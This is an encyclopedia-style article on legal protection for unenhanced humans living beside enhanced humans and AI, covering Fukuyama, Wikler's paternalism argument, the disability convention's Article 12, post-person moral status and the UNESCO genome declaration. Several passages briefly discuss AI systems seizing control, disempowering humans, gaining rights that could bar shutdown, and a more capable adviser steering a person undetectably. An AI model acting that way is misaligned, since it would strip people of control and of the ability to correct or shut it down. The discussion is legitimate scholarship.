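# Legal protection of unenhanced humans in a world of enhanced minds

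## Unenhanced humans and the kinds of law that could protect them

Legal protection of unenhanced humans means the existing or proposed rules that would secure the rights and standing of ordinary people who live alongside much more capable minds, whether technologically enhanced people or AI systems. Few existing laws were written for this purpose, so writers on the subject mostly borrow from embryo-editing bans, disability rights, equality law, company law and the new statutes on AI.

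In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama asked what becomes of political rights if we can breed "some people with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs". The image comes from Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to Roger Weightman on 24 June 1826 that "the mass of mankind has not been born with saddles on their backs". On Fukuyama's reading, the equality in the Declaration of Independence rests on the empirical fact that humans are by nature roughly alike, and biotechnology could make that fact untrue. In a May 2002 talk on the book, he explained that elites would get genetic enhancement first and would build their social advantages into their children's genes.

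Lawmakers could ban the creation of enhanced people who might claim a natural title to rule others. Or they could stop basing equal rights on the fact that nobody is born with such a title, so that the rights would survive if this ceased to be true. Fukuyama favoured prevention, through national regulation and, where that fails, international rules. This fits the history Fukuyama gave the 2002 audience, in which rights spread as people learned from experience that nobody is born with a natural title to rule. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, interprets that history differently. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) calls personhood "a political achievement" that followed changes in moral sentiment rather than a discovery about what people are. If that is right, a wide gap in ability need not end equal rights, though political decisions could still withdraw them.

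### The basic terms

An unenhanced human is a person whose abilities lie in the ordinary human range and have not been raised by genetic, neural or similar technology, such as a schoolteacher with an unedited genome and no brain implant. An enhanced mind is any mind, human or artificial, well above that range. Enhancement is an intervention that raises a healthy person's abilities rather than treating or preventing disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) gives the example of surgery to strengthen an ankle, which is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy cyclist who wants an edge over rivals.

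Genome editing alters DNA at chosen places. Somatic editing changes a patient's body cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Human genome editing* reports that doctors have already used it to treat sickle-cell disease. Heritable genome editing, also called germline editing, changes eggs, sperm or embryos so that the resulting child and its descendants carry the change. WHO separately classifies laboratory research on embryos that never leads to a pregnancy, and a law can permit that research while forbidding clinics to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

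Moral status is how much a being's interests or rights matter for its own sake. A dog has moral status if there is some reason to spare it pain for its own sake, whatever the effect on its owner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, all beings with full moral status have it equally. Philosophers disagree about whether a far more capable mind could have a higher status.

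Legal personhood is recognition by law as a holder of rights and duties, and it does not closely match moral status. Roman law treated slaves as property, while New Zealand has made a river a legal person, and Chesterman also mentions temples in India. The most common nonhuman legal person is the company. The opening section of the US Code, *Words denoting number, gender, and so forth*, defines "person" in federal statutes to include corporations and partnerships as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. The rights that come with personhood can expand. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that the US Supreme Court affirmed free speech rights for corporations in 2010 and gave privately held ones freedom of religion in 2014. No AI system is yet a legal person, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. Lawyers trace what an AI system does back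 to a legal person, and through it to identifiable humans.

Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and to exercise them oneself. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities describes laws that let a disabled person own property but do not always respect that person's decision to sell it. The owner then holds the right while somebody else makes the decisions about it.

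### Where enhancement begins

Any statute on enhancement needs a boundary, and familiar cases show how hard it is to find one.

Vaccination is ordinary medicine, even though it raises a healthy person's immune defences, sometimes above anything typical of the species. The definition above counts vaccines as medicine only because it includes the words "or preventing disease", but ambitious interventions can also pass as prevention. In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, the philosophers Bostrom and Roache (2008) give the example of slowing ageing, which lowers the risk of illness and is also about as large an enhancement as anyone could want.

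Caffeine fits the definition because it raises alertness in healthy people, though nobody regards it as a threat to equal citizenship. Healthy people take modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, for a similar effect. The German legal scholar Marion Albers reports in Albers, Hoffmann and Reinhardt's *Human Rights and Human Nature* (2014) that people usually distinguish such drugs from caffeine by their medical origin, side effects or addictive potential, and that these grounds are disputed. The size of the effect is probably what matters for protecting ordinary people.

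In embryo selection, a clinic tests several embryos and the parents choose one. This does not raise anyone's abilities, and the child's genome is unaltered, so a ban on heritable editing does not cover it. Yet selection leads to one of the stratified futures in *Our Posthuman Future*, where the wealthy routinely screen embryos until a young person's looks and intelligence increasingly indicate his or her social background.

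Brain implants raise a different difficulty because the same device might serve both patients and healthy buyers. A cochlear implant treats deafness, whereas a memory chip in a healthy brain would be enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there are no enhancement technologies as such, only enhancing uses, and that developers will almost always have some therapeutic use to justify testing and sale. Banning a type of device would therefore harm patients, and enforcing a ban on enhancing uses would require monitoring how people use their devices in daily life.

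A person with a capable AI assistant can produce legal drafts and computer programs well beyond their own skill, with an unchanged brain. By the definition above, that person remains unenhanced, and the enhanced mind, if there is one, is the assistant. Bostrom and Roache ask how "internal" an intervention must be to count as an enhancement. Their examples range from laser eye surgery through contact lenses and glasses to software that enlarges text and a personal assistant who handles paperwork. If an enhancement need not be internal, every tool is one, but anyone who requires it to be internal has to explain why its location matters morally.

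Philosophers have tried to draw the line between treatment and enhancement in several ways. One is to let the medical professions decide what counts as treatment, but they have long tended to turn new problems into medical ones. Defining treatment as restoring "normal functioning" seems firmer, but it doesn't easily cover vaccines, which are given to healthy people. Defining it as care for a diagnosable disease makes the line depend on how diseases are diagnosed. In the 2002 talk, Fukuyama argued that attention deficit disorder describes the far end of a normal spread in how well children sit still, with a wide grey zone of prescribing around it. In the same talk, he proposed steering technology toward therapy and away from human redesign, which would require regulators to draw a line through that grey zone.

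A person's medical history is also a poor guide to their ability. Suppose cognitive ability follows a bell curve. Bostrom and Roache imagine someone whom an intervention lifts from two standard deviations below the average to one below. That person has been enhanced, but about 84 per cent of people still score higher. Someone else starts two standard deviations above the average, loses one to a neurological disease, and remains above average while ill. A law to protect the unenhanced could take effect when someone undergoes a certain procedure or when a certain gap in ability opens. The gap is harder to prove in court than the procedure, but it is what people actually fear.

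### Two routes to enhanced minds

Genetic enhancement of cognition is still only a prospect. In the interview *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, the podcaster Joseph Walker counts three children from edited embryos, all in China, and the scientist responsible was trying to make them resistant to HIV. A few companies now pursue embryo editing, but Albers calls it highly problematic to assume that abilities are closely linked to particular genes, outside the known single-cause cases, and an edited child would take about twenty years to grow up. AI systems, by contrast, already exceed human experts on many tasks at the end of 2026, and legal writers have begun to plan for systems that exceed them on all. *Against Coercion* (November 2026) sets out terms on which humans might live with a superintelligent AI, and *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (October 2026) considers whether humans could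 still lawfully shut down an AI system that had rights. An enhanced child would be a human being with full rights from birth, whereas an AI system has no rights and begins as somebody's property, so for now the law that governs it is largely law about the people who own and use it.

### The harms that people fear

Loss of liberties has the firmest precedent. The UN Committee reports that many disabled people whom states have denied legal capacity have lost the right to vote, to marry and found a family, to consent to medical treatment, and to live at liberty. States often deny capacity using a functional test of whether a person can understand a decision and weigh the relevant information. Someone who fails loses the power to decide. The pass mark for such a test need not be the ordinary human level, and much abler minds could set it so high that every unenhanced adult fails.

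A similar argument could support excluding unenhanced people from office. Fukuyama reminded Walker that children cannot vote because adults think their mental capabilities insufficiently developed, and saw a strong case for withholding full rights from a humanlike species that never developed past the age of seven. Compared with enhanced people, unenhanced adults could be in the position of that species. Opinions differ more about work. When Walker raised the prospect of machines that make human labour redundant, Fukuyama rejected the premise because he thought human desires have no limit. He also insisted that people draw their dignity from work and would not accept a basic income in its place. Competition might exclude unenhanced people to some extent even without a rule. In the essay *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama asked whether anyone could hold back once some had moved ahead.

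The saddle in Jefferson's image stands for exploitation. Fukuyama thinks it unlikely that anyone will deliberately engineer a servile caste like the lowest ranks in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. He thinks it more likely that elites will drift apart from the rest genetically and then call for "different classes of rights". He cites the Middle Ages as a precedent, when bad nutrition left the poor shorter and less mentally developed than aristocrats, and the visible difference strengthened belief in political rank. He made this remark in conversation and gave no data, but if it is even roughly right, a modest gap was enough to have that effect.

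The remaining fear is that people could lose collective control without losing any individual rights. They might go on voting and owning property while systems they cannot understand or overrule come to make the decisions that shape their lives. Writers on AI call this disempowerment, and it can happen suddenly or gradually. Fukuyama regards the delegation of real power to machines as the big issue with AI, and suspects that people will eventually hand over even life-and-death decisions.

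### Four kinds of protection

The laws and proposals that answer these fears fall into four kinds.

- A preventive ban protects people by stopping more capable minds from coming into existence. Example: a criminal law against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.
- A status guarantee gives everyone the same basic rights however large the gap in ability. Example: Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, under which disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others.
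- A reserved power keeps a decision, office or asset in human hands. Example: a constitution that allows only human beings to sit as judges.
- Mutual rights give more capable minds rights of their own, so that they gain from respecting those of humans. Example: the proposal in *Against Coercion* that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computing resources it runs on.

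A preventive ban doesn't depend on the goodwill of enhanced minds, because it keeps them from existing, but it has to work every time. A status guarantee has to hold once they exist, and the record with today's small gaps in mental ability is not encouraging. In most of the government reports it had examined by 2014, the UN Committee found states still treating mental capacity and legal capacity as the same thing. Some legal theory would weaken the guarantee further. Kregul (2026), in *Legal Status of the Posthuman*, contrasts a law that stays centred on human beings with one that ties personhood to cognitive and moral competence, and judges the second potentially more just in the long run. That approach would be the more dangerous one for unenhanced humans, because it makes their legal standing depend on abilities in which they fall short.

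Reserved powers and mutual rights both respond to the risk that abler minds may come to run the institutions that enforce the rules. A reserved power keeps some of those institutions under human control, for as long as the humans in them understand what they are signing. Mutual rights rely on self-interest. *Against Coercion* argues that AI systems would want the contract as protection against one another, and would help humans suppress any system that tried to seize control. This argument assumes that the AI systems are roughly balanced in power and that humans remain worth having as partners. Critics also fear that rights for AI would make an off-switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* replies that courts already balance rights against one another, and that a shutdown with due process would remain lawful. Chesterman, who opposes legal personality for AI at present, thinks the question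 may eventually become whether AI systems "will recognize us".

### Treaties, declarations and statutes

How effective each of these protections is depends partly on its legal form. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds only those that join it. The disability convention is a treaty, so the states that have joined it have legal duties under Article 12.

A declaration sets out principles but does not bind anyone. Recommendations and policy statements from international bodies are not binding either. In July 2019 the head of WHO stated that it would be "irresponsible at this time" for anyone to proceed with clinical uses of germline editing. WHO's expert committee later published recommendations, but these cannot make or change international law, whatever their moral authority, as the British health-policy group PHG Foundation explains in *What does ‘good governance’ look like for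 genome editing?* The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots urged the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced machines, but did not create one.

A national statute binds people and companies within a country's jurisdiction, which usually ends at the border, and courts can enforce it with fines or prison. Fukuyama considered the objection that researchers facing a ban would move somewhere more permissive. He answered that people also get away with robbery and murder, which is no reason to legalise either. This analogy works for local harms, since preventing one robbery is a gain even if others go ahead. A preventive ban fits it less well, because a much more capable mind created lawfully in one country can affect people in all the others.

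## Whether more capable minds could justly restrict ordinary people

Most proposals to protect unenhanced humans assume that an enhanced majority would be wrong to take away their liberties. The American bioethicist Daniel Wikler challenges that assumption in a chapter of the Oxford collection *Human Enhancement*. Fukuyama feared that biotechnology would falsify the factual claim on which equal rights rest, but Wikler regards that claim as already false. In *Human Enhancement Ethics*, the collection's editors, Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), summarise him as arguing that egalitarians have never needed to think that everyone has the same mental capacities, only that all competent adults should have the same civic status. Whether unenhanced people keep that status then depends on who counts as competent.

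### Wikler's argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. A society may restrict the liberty of adults who cannot manage their own affairs, for those adults' own good. Existing law does this when it bars people from voting, takes financial decisions out of their hands or limits their freedom of movement.
2. Whether people can manage their affairs depends on how hard those affairs are, as well as on their own minds.
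3. Societies set much of this difficulty themselves, and they set it to suit the majority.
4. Suppose a majority stood as far above ordinary adults as ordinary adults stand above people whom courts now judge incompetent. It would arrange life at its own level, and ordinary adults would make ruinous mistakes there.
5. The majority could then restrict ordinary adults for their own good, on the ground that step 1 already accepts.

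According to Bostrom and Savulescu, Wikler tentatively concludes that cognitively superior people could justly restrict the rest, and might even have a duty to treat them paternalistically, at least in some circumstances. The majority in Wikler's argument acts as a conscientious guardian and does not exploit people as Jefferson's booted riders do, so laws against exploitation would not apply to it.

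The second step is the least familiar. In the Overcoming Bias blog thread *They do not want society to regress to accommodate them*, commenters on an extract from Wikler took the point to be that intelligence matters more in New York than on a farm. Someone with a mild intellectual disability might run their own life on the farm but need help in New York, even though their mind is the same.

A home loan illustrates these steps. Anna, an unenhanced schoolteacher, can read a fixed-rate loan today and say what she will owe each month. Suppose the enhanced majority prefers a loan whose repayments depend on thirty conditions, such as energy prices or the borrower's health, each of which either holds or fails in a given year. These conditions can combine in more than a billion ways, each with its own repayment. Enhanced borrowers can see which combinations are likely and which are dangerous. Suppose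 one in a thousand of them loses the home, compared with one in five unenhanced borrowers. The contract is honest, and enhanced borrowers pay less because it lets lenders price risk finely.

A judge applies the functional test, which asks whether Anna can understand and weigh the relevant information. She can do this for the fixed-rate loan but not for the new one, so the judge appoints a guardian to borrow for her. Employers, hospitals and pension funds then adopt contracts of the same kind, and the guardian's powers grow with each one. By the same reasoning, Anna would lose her vote in a referendum on a budget that only enhanced people can follow.

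Even if the loan would ruin Anna, it doesn't follow that the law must restrict her. Parliament could make lenders offer a fixed-rate version at a higher price, pay for an adviser, or forbid lenders to sell the complex loan to people who cannot follow it. American securities rules already do something like the last of these. They close many private investments to most adults, largely through tests of income and wealth, but those adults keep their full legal capacity because the rules mainly govern what the issuer may sell and to whom.

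All these remedies impose something on the majority, so much of the dispute is over who should bear the burden of keeping society simple. One commenter in the blog thread objected to Wikler's discussion of a "natural, inalienable right" to live in a simple society, calling it a straw man. The commenter wrote that disabled adults already vote, marry and hold jobs in a complicated society if they have the support they need. This seems a fair objection to the argument as well as to the phrase, because Wikler's conclusion holds only if support would fail or cost too much. Whether it would depends on how wide the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people becomes.

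### Competence as a threshold

Wikler distinguishes a relative view of civic status from a threshold view. On the relative view, people are competent if they don't fall too far below the average, so a large enough rise in the average would make ordinary people incompetent even if their own abilities stayed the same. This is hard to believe, because people don't lose the ability to run a household when others become more intelligent. On the threshold view, people are competent if they have a certain level of ability, and ability above that level doesn't affect their civic status. An adult who qualifies today would therefore still qualify however capable others became.

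The threshold view is the natural reply to Wikler, but it must specify what people need enough ability to do. If the answer is "the ordinary business of life", the threshold rises as that business gets harder. It stays fixed only if the law names specific abilities, such as following a plain explanation and knowing one's own aims, and requires businesses and officials to deal with people in ways that demand no more than those abilities.

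The law of England and Wales gives ordinary people some protection against such restrictions. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have capacity and does not treat an unwise decision as proof that they lack it. Nobody may find a person unable to understand something without first trying an explanation suited to that person, such as one in simple language. The Act also applies only where the inability comes from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Anna has neither, so a court could not use the Act against her, however baffling she found the loan.

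That last requirement would give unenhanced people valuable protection, but critics have good reasons to oppose it. They say it singles out disabled people, since other adults may make decisions they don't understand without anyone testing them. Some reformers would keep only a functional test and apply it to everyone. This is fairer among minds of roughly equal ability, but in Anna's world it would expose every unenhanced adult to the test. Keeping the requirement might not protect them either, because enhanced doctors could come to describe an ordinary brain as impaired.

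Some bioethicists, including Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, have favoured a sliding scale, on which a riskier decision demands more competence. DeMarco argues against it in *Competence and Paternalism* (2002). The scale would be dangerous for unenhanced people because abler minds would find risks in decisions that now look harmless, and each new risk would raise the standard that Anna has to meet. Buchanan is also the main defender of humans' equal moral status discussed below, which shows that equal status settles little about who may make their own decisions.

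Guardianship need not be total. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, whose title uses the vocabulary of its time, questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. It argues that limited guardianship gives people more freedom while keeping the protection they need. Anna would keep every decision she could manage and lose only the one about the loan. This is much better than losing every decision, but it only slows the process in the example, because the limits depend on tasks that the majority keeps making harder.

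### The liberal reply

In 2023 the philosopher Michael Gentzel answered Wikler with an argument from classical liberalism. Gentzel accepts that liberalism allows competent people to restrict incompetent people for their own good. But Gentzel argues that this permission does not extend to the enhanced restricting the cognitively normal, because it comes from the incompetence of the person restricted, not from someone else's superior ability.

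John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) supplies a version of the threshold on which this reply depends. Mill denied that society may compel sane adults for their own good, and confined the principle to people "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". Ordinary humans meet that condition, and would still meet it if someone else became far better at discussion. But Mill, who worked for the East India Company, also thought despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided that it improved them. Although the threshold was fixed in theory, the people in power still decided who had reached it.

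Mill also had practical grounds for distrusting paternalism. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* reduces them to two risks, that states will abuse the power and that they will misjudge what is good for others. Enhanced officials would probably make fewer mistakes about which loan will ruin Anna, although a commenter in the Overcoming Bias thread doubted that cleverness alone is enough to know another person's interests. But the danger of abuse would grow, because Anna and her friends would struggle to detect it. Gentzel's reply is therefore safer if it rests on the principle rather than on the fallibility of guardians.

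### Article 12 and its critics

Article 12 of the UN disability convention would rule out the first step of Wikler's argument. In General comment No. 1, the UN Committee reads the article as distinguishing mental capacity, the decision-making skill that varies from person to person, from legal capacity, which all human beings have because they are human. On this reading, a real or supposed deficit in that skill cannot justify taking away legal capacity. The Committee therefore rejects the functional test, along with cruder tests that look only at a diagnosis or at the wisdom of a particular choice.

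The Committee wants supported decision-making to replace guardianship. A guardian decides for the person, usually based on what seems best for them, whereas a supporter explains the options or helps the person communicate but leaves the decision to them. If nobody can find out what a person wants even after significant efforts, as with someone in a coma, whoever acts for them must follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences. This standard replaces the older one of best interests.

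For Anna, this would mean that no judge could give someone else control of her borrowing. The state would have to provide her with an adviser, whose advice she could ignore. But the convention might not cover Anna. It protects people whose long-term impairments, in interaction with barriers, may hinder their full participation in society, and an ordinary brain is not an impairment by today's standards. Article 12 would cover her if enhanced people came to call her brain impaired. Otherwise, she would have to rely on general human rights law, such as everyone's right to recognition as a person before the law.

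The convention also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence. The Committee lists fear, threats, deception and manipulation in the relationship among the signs of undue influence. A much more capable adviser could steer Anna without leaving any sign that she or another unenhanced person would notice. The decision would still legally be hers, but the adviser would be making it in practice. Unenhanced advisers would be easier to check, but they might not understand the loan.

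Critics strongly dispute the Committee's reading. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights*, argued that abolishing substitute decisions and involuntary treatment would endanger disabled people's own rights to health, liberty, life and access to justice. They were concerned about people in severe psychosis who refuse treatment and come to serious harm. Critics add that following the "best interpretation" of an unconscious patient's will is still deciding for the patient. The treaty also does not say that states must abolish guardianship. It requires safeguards that are proportionate and apply for the shortest time possible, which is compatible with temporary guardianship. When Canada joined, it reserved the right to continue using substitute decision-making, and Australia declared that it reads the convention as allowing this as a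 last resort.

Practice is also divided. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 largely removed guardianship for disabled adults. But McDonough and Taylor find that schools elsewhere still emphasise guardianship when preparing disabled pupils for adult life, because they assume some paternalism will be justified throughout these pupils' lives.

Some of these objections do not apply to unenhanced people. Anna is neither psychotic nor unconscious, and she can say what she wants, so hers is not one of the hardest cases for Article 12. Two other difficulties do apply to her. First, equal legal capacity includes the power to bind oneself, so a lender could hold her to a ruinous contract that she had every right to sign. Second, a person's settled will can conflict with a present preference. Anna wants a secure home but also wants this loan. An enhanced adviser could interpret respect for her will as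 a reason to refuse her the loan, which would restore the guardian's power to overrule her.

### Whether a status above personhood is possible

Guardianship, even when oppressive, is justified as serving the person under it. A claim to higher moral status would go further and let enhanced people use ordinary ones for the good of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, full moral status involves a very stringent presumption against destroying a being or experimenting on it. Philosophers have asked whether any being could have a higher status. They call such beings "post-persons" or "supra-persons" and ordinary humans "mere persons."

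Buchanan doubts that post-persons are possible. He favours the view that a being becomes a person once it can reason about what to do and take part in practices in which people answer to one another for their conduct. How well it does these things makes no difference, so improving these abilities would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being", as Agar quotes him in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*. Some people already reason much better than others, and few people conclude that they count for more. If Buchanan is right, enhanced people may do to an ordinary person only what ordinary people may do to one another. They could not kill Anna for her organs or experiment on her without her consent, but they could still become her guardians if she failed a test of competence.

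McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspects that Buchanan is right about mere increases in ability. But self-consciousness and the other plausible grounds of human status seem to have emerged as evolution improved capacities that animals already had, and further enhancement could produce something equally new. McMahan suggests this could be a strong kind of free will that many philosophers think humans lack, or a successor to empathy that would let a being experience someone else's mental states while reflecting on them from its own point of view. He concedes that these speculations prove nothing, but still finds the idea of a single threshold, with all humans above it and all animals below, "too congenial to be true".

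Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, argues that one threshold doesn't rule out another. A language school may put everyone with middling Spanish in the same class and still run an advanced class. Agar calls this a weak threshold, because only large differences matter. The equality of existing humans is compatible with a weak threshold, since the whole range of human ability might fit into one class.

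Buchanan also asks why nobody can describe the higher status. Agar answers that its criteria would be cognitive, so anyone who fully understood them would already satisfy them. He concludes that we should defer to sincere minds more capable than ours, as a moderately good mathematics student defers to a better one about whether 0.999 recurring equals 1. Agar predicts that those minds would recognise a higher status. He argues that we know of three levels of status, held by rocks, sentient animals and persons, and that it would be surprising if the unlimited range of ability above ours contained no fourth.

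This is a weak basis for an induction. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objects that talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. Rocks have no moral status because nothing we do can hurt them. If so, the step from rocks to sheep reflects the fact that sheep can be harmed, which is little evidence of a further step above persons. Deference is also a problem because the minds whose verdict Agar would accept have a stake in it. Agar requires them to be sincere, but people have sincerely held self-serving beliefs about those they considered inferior.

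David DeGrazia's argument is harder to reject because it starts from what Buchanan accepts. If accountability gives persons their status, it matters that accountability comes in degrees. A well-trained dog is slightly accountable, because its owner can expect it not to bite family friends, but we don't count it as a person on that basis. DeGrazia imagines post-persons in 2145 who are consistently impartial when morality requires it, reason as well under stress as at leisure, and almost never act against their own judgement. To them, human accountability might look as slight as the dog's looks to us. DeGrazia concludes that they would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals.

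A defender of human equality can reply that humans differ in kind from dogs, because humans can give reasons, dispute them and change their minds. DeGrazia's case does not rule this out. But the defender then has to explain why enhanced minds could not surpass us by a similar difference in kind. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that there is no principled way to hold both that all persons are equal and that persons rank above animals.

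### What a higher status would permit

McMahan starts by noting that hardly anyone thinks humans are strictly inviolable. Most people would accept killing one innocent person if that were the only way to save enough others from being murdered. Suppose the threshold is a thousand. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons would justify killing one ordinary person, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. On these figures, ordinary people lose some protection, but not much, and the loss matters only in very rare emergencies.

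Agar expects much heavier losses. Among humans, the hope of a great benefit does not seem to justify sacrificing anyone, and strict rules protect the subjects of medical research however promising the experiment. Animals have no such protection, and researchers carry out painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Agar suggests that persons may be protected because they can reason about what to do, which would still be true after post-persons arrived, or only because nobody has higher moral status. He prefers the second explanation because higher beings are allowed to use lower ones at every other level we know. Ordinary people would then lose their protection once post-persons existed, and post-persons could experiment on them to study their own diseases, for which such close relatives would be good models.

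The evidence doesn't favour the second explanation as much as Agar supposes. Carrots and monkeys are lower in status than humans, but they also lack practical reason, so both explanations predict that humans may use them. If Agar is nonetheless right, his post-persons never exceed their moral rights. A statute guaranteeing Anna equal protection would then deny them something they were entitled to, and they could repeal it in good conscience.

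DeGrazia tentatively prefers to drop levels of moral status. All sentient beings would then matter morally, and differences in treatment would have to follow from differences in their interests. Nobody could justify experimenting on Anna merely by claiming that she had lower status. But DeGrazia also accepts that four people in a sinking lifeboat may throw a dog overboard to save themselves, plausibly because the dog loses less by dying. If post-persons have much longer and richer lives ahead of them than Anna has, the same reasoning would justify throwing her overboard before them.

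Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Terrill reserves a single top status for post-persons, which leaves ordinary humans with the partial status that animals have now. This demotion depends a good deal on Terrill's definition of post-persons as beings with a higher status than ours. Terrill's more useful point is that people who fear demotion have a reason to strengthen the protections attached to lower status while they still make the rules. Stricter limits on animal experiments would be an obvious place to start.

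### Whether creating such beings would be wrong

Agar concludes that nobody should create post-persons, or enhance cognition to a degree that risks creating them. Once they existed, their needs would rightly come before ours, but we have no duty to create them. This amounts to a moral case for a preventive ban, unusual in assuming that the enhanced would behave perfectly. *The perils of post persons*, a largely sympathetic commentary, argues that the threat is greater than Agar allows.

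Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees that post-persons may be possible but rejects Agar's conclusion. Agar predicts that ordinary people would end up worse off overall, as monkeys have under humans. Douglas points out that humans often mistreat monkeys, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone, so the right comparison is with a world in which humans treated animals only as morality allows. Monkeys might not be worse off in that world, especially if morality required humans to compensate them for harm.

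Douglas thinks that even uncompensated harm might be outweighed. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would suffer, but it isn't clear that the observer should refuse, given how rich many human lives are. Post-persons' lives might be richer still, and existing people who became post-persons would gain protection. In an earlier paper, Douglas gave another answer, that ordinary humans might lose some immunity to harm without the overall distribution of immunity across beings getting worse.

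If the gains elsewhere were large enough, Douglas would still allow others to make Anna more liable to sacrifice, without her consent. Legal rights exist largely to prevent that kind of trade, so a constitution that gave them serious weight could support the ban Agar favours even if Douglas had the stronger moral argument. Hauskeller goes further than Douglas. He doubts that radically enhanced people would have a higher status, and he denies that creating them would be wrong if they did.

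### Digital minds with stronger claims

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raise the same problem for AI systems. Some digital minds might be what they call super-patients, with a higher moral status than humans. Others might be super-beneficiaries, which would get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Software is cheap to copy and can run faster than a brain, and its designers might give it pleasures more intense or lasting than any evolution gave us.

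A super-beneficiary can have a stronger claim to resources than a human without having a higher moral status. Suppose Anna's income could support a thousand digital minds, each as happy as she is. If every mind counts equally, the money would do about a thousand times as much good if it went to them. Buchanan's threshold cannot protect her, because the argument for giving them the money depends on how many of them there are, even if each has the same status as she does.

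Shulman and Bostrom warn that disregarding digital minds with enormous moral claims could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. People who sought only the greatest total well-being might give these minds all resources and let humans die out once humans were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom therefore want people to plan which kinds of digital mind to create, since declining to create a mind with such claims is easier to justify than disregarding one that exists.

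They also consider three ways of dividing resources: humans keep everything, super-beneficiaries take everything, or super-beneficiaries take 99.99 per cent and leave humans 0.01 per cent. Measured by total well-being, the third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. Humans might also find it nearly as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could vastly expand the economy. If the economy grew ten thousandfold, 0.01 per cent of it would equal today's entire economy.

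The bargain looks generous only if growth on that scale occurs, and it lasts only if the digital minds keep to it after humans can no longer enforce it. It also does not answer Wikler's argument, because Anna could own a fortune and still have a guardian who decides how to spend it.

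## The UNESCO genome declaration and the attempt at a binding treaty

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Nine months later the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, unanimously adopted the *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997). The UN General Assembly endorsed it in December 1998. Most of its 25 articles concern patients, research subjects and the conduct of science. Its drafters seem to have had in mind people who might face discrimination because of a genetic test, rather than unenhanced people in an enhanced society, but some of the articles would matter to both.

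### What the declaration guarantees

Under Article 1, the human genome underlies the unity of the human family and is the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". The deep seabed, by contrast, is the "common heritage of mankind" under the law of the sea, so no state may claim it and an international authority manages it for everyone. Article 1's symbolic wording gives nobody comparable rights over human DNA, so a government could hardly use it to stop a foreign clinic from altering the human genome.

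Article 2 gives everyone a right to respect for their dignity and rights regardless of their genetic characteristics, so a person with a heavily altered genome is included even if a shared genome underlies human unity. This guarantee of status protects an edited child from people who think the child less than human. It also protects Anna, the unenhanced schoolteacher who could not follow the complex loan, from anyone who claims to be more than human. Article 3 adds that the genome "by its nature evolves", which makes it hard to read the declaration as a promise to keep the species as it is.

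Article 6 forbids discrimination based on genetic characteristics if it is meant to infringe human rights or has that effect. Suppose a bank refuses Anna a loan because she lacks an edited gene variant that improves memory. The refusal is based on a genetic characteristic, but Anna would still have to show that it infringes a human right, and there is no general right to a loan. If the bank instead set an exam that only people with the variant could pass, its lawyers would argue that it selects on performance, not genes. Most discrimination in an enhanced society would probably take this form. The article also would not protect Anna if the bank's favoured customers owed their ability to brain implants or AI.

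She might instead ask for the enhancement itself, since Article 12 requires that the benefits of genetics be available to all. But the same article describes the purpose of applied research as relieving suffering and improving health, so it better supports a claim to treatment than a claim to a superior memory.

Article 11 of the declaration bans reproductive cloning, which produces a child with nearly the same genes as an existing person, as contrary to human dignity. It is the only reproductive technique the declaration bans by name. A clone would have no better genes than the person copied, so the ban does little for anyone who fears enhanced minds. Heritable editing appears only in Article 24, which asks UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a panel of independent experts, to advise on practices that "could be contrary to human dignity, such as germ-line interventions".

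### Legal force and later advice

The declaration is not legally binding, as UNESCO has said, and a state that does nothing to implement it faces no penalty. Its introduction refers to a "moral commitment". An accompanying resolution urged states to pass laws where necessary and to keep UNESCO informed of what they did. In 1999 UNESCO endorsed guidelines for implementing the declaration.

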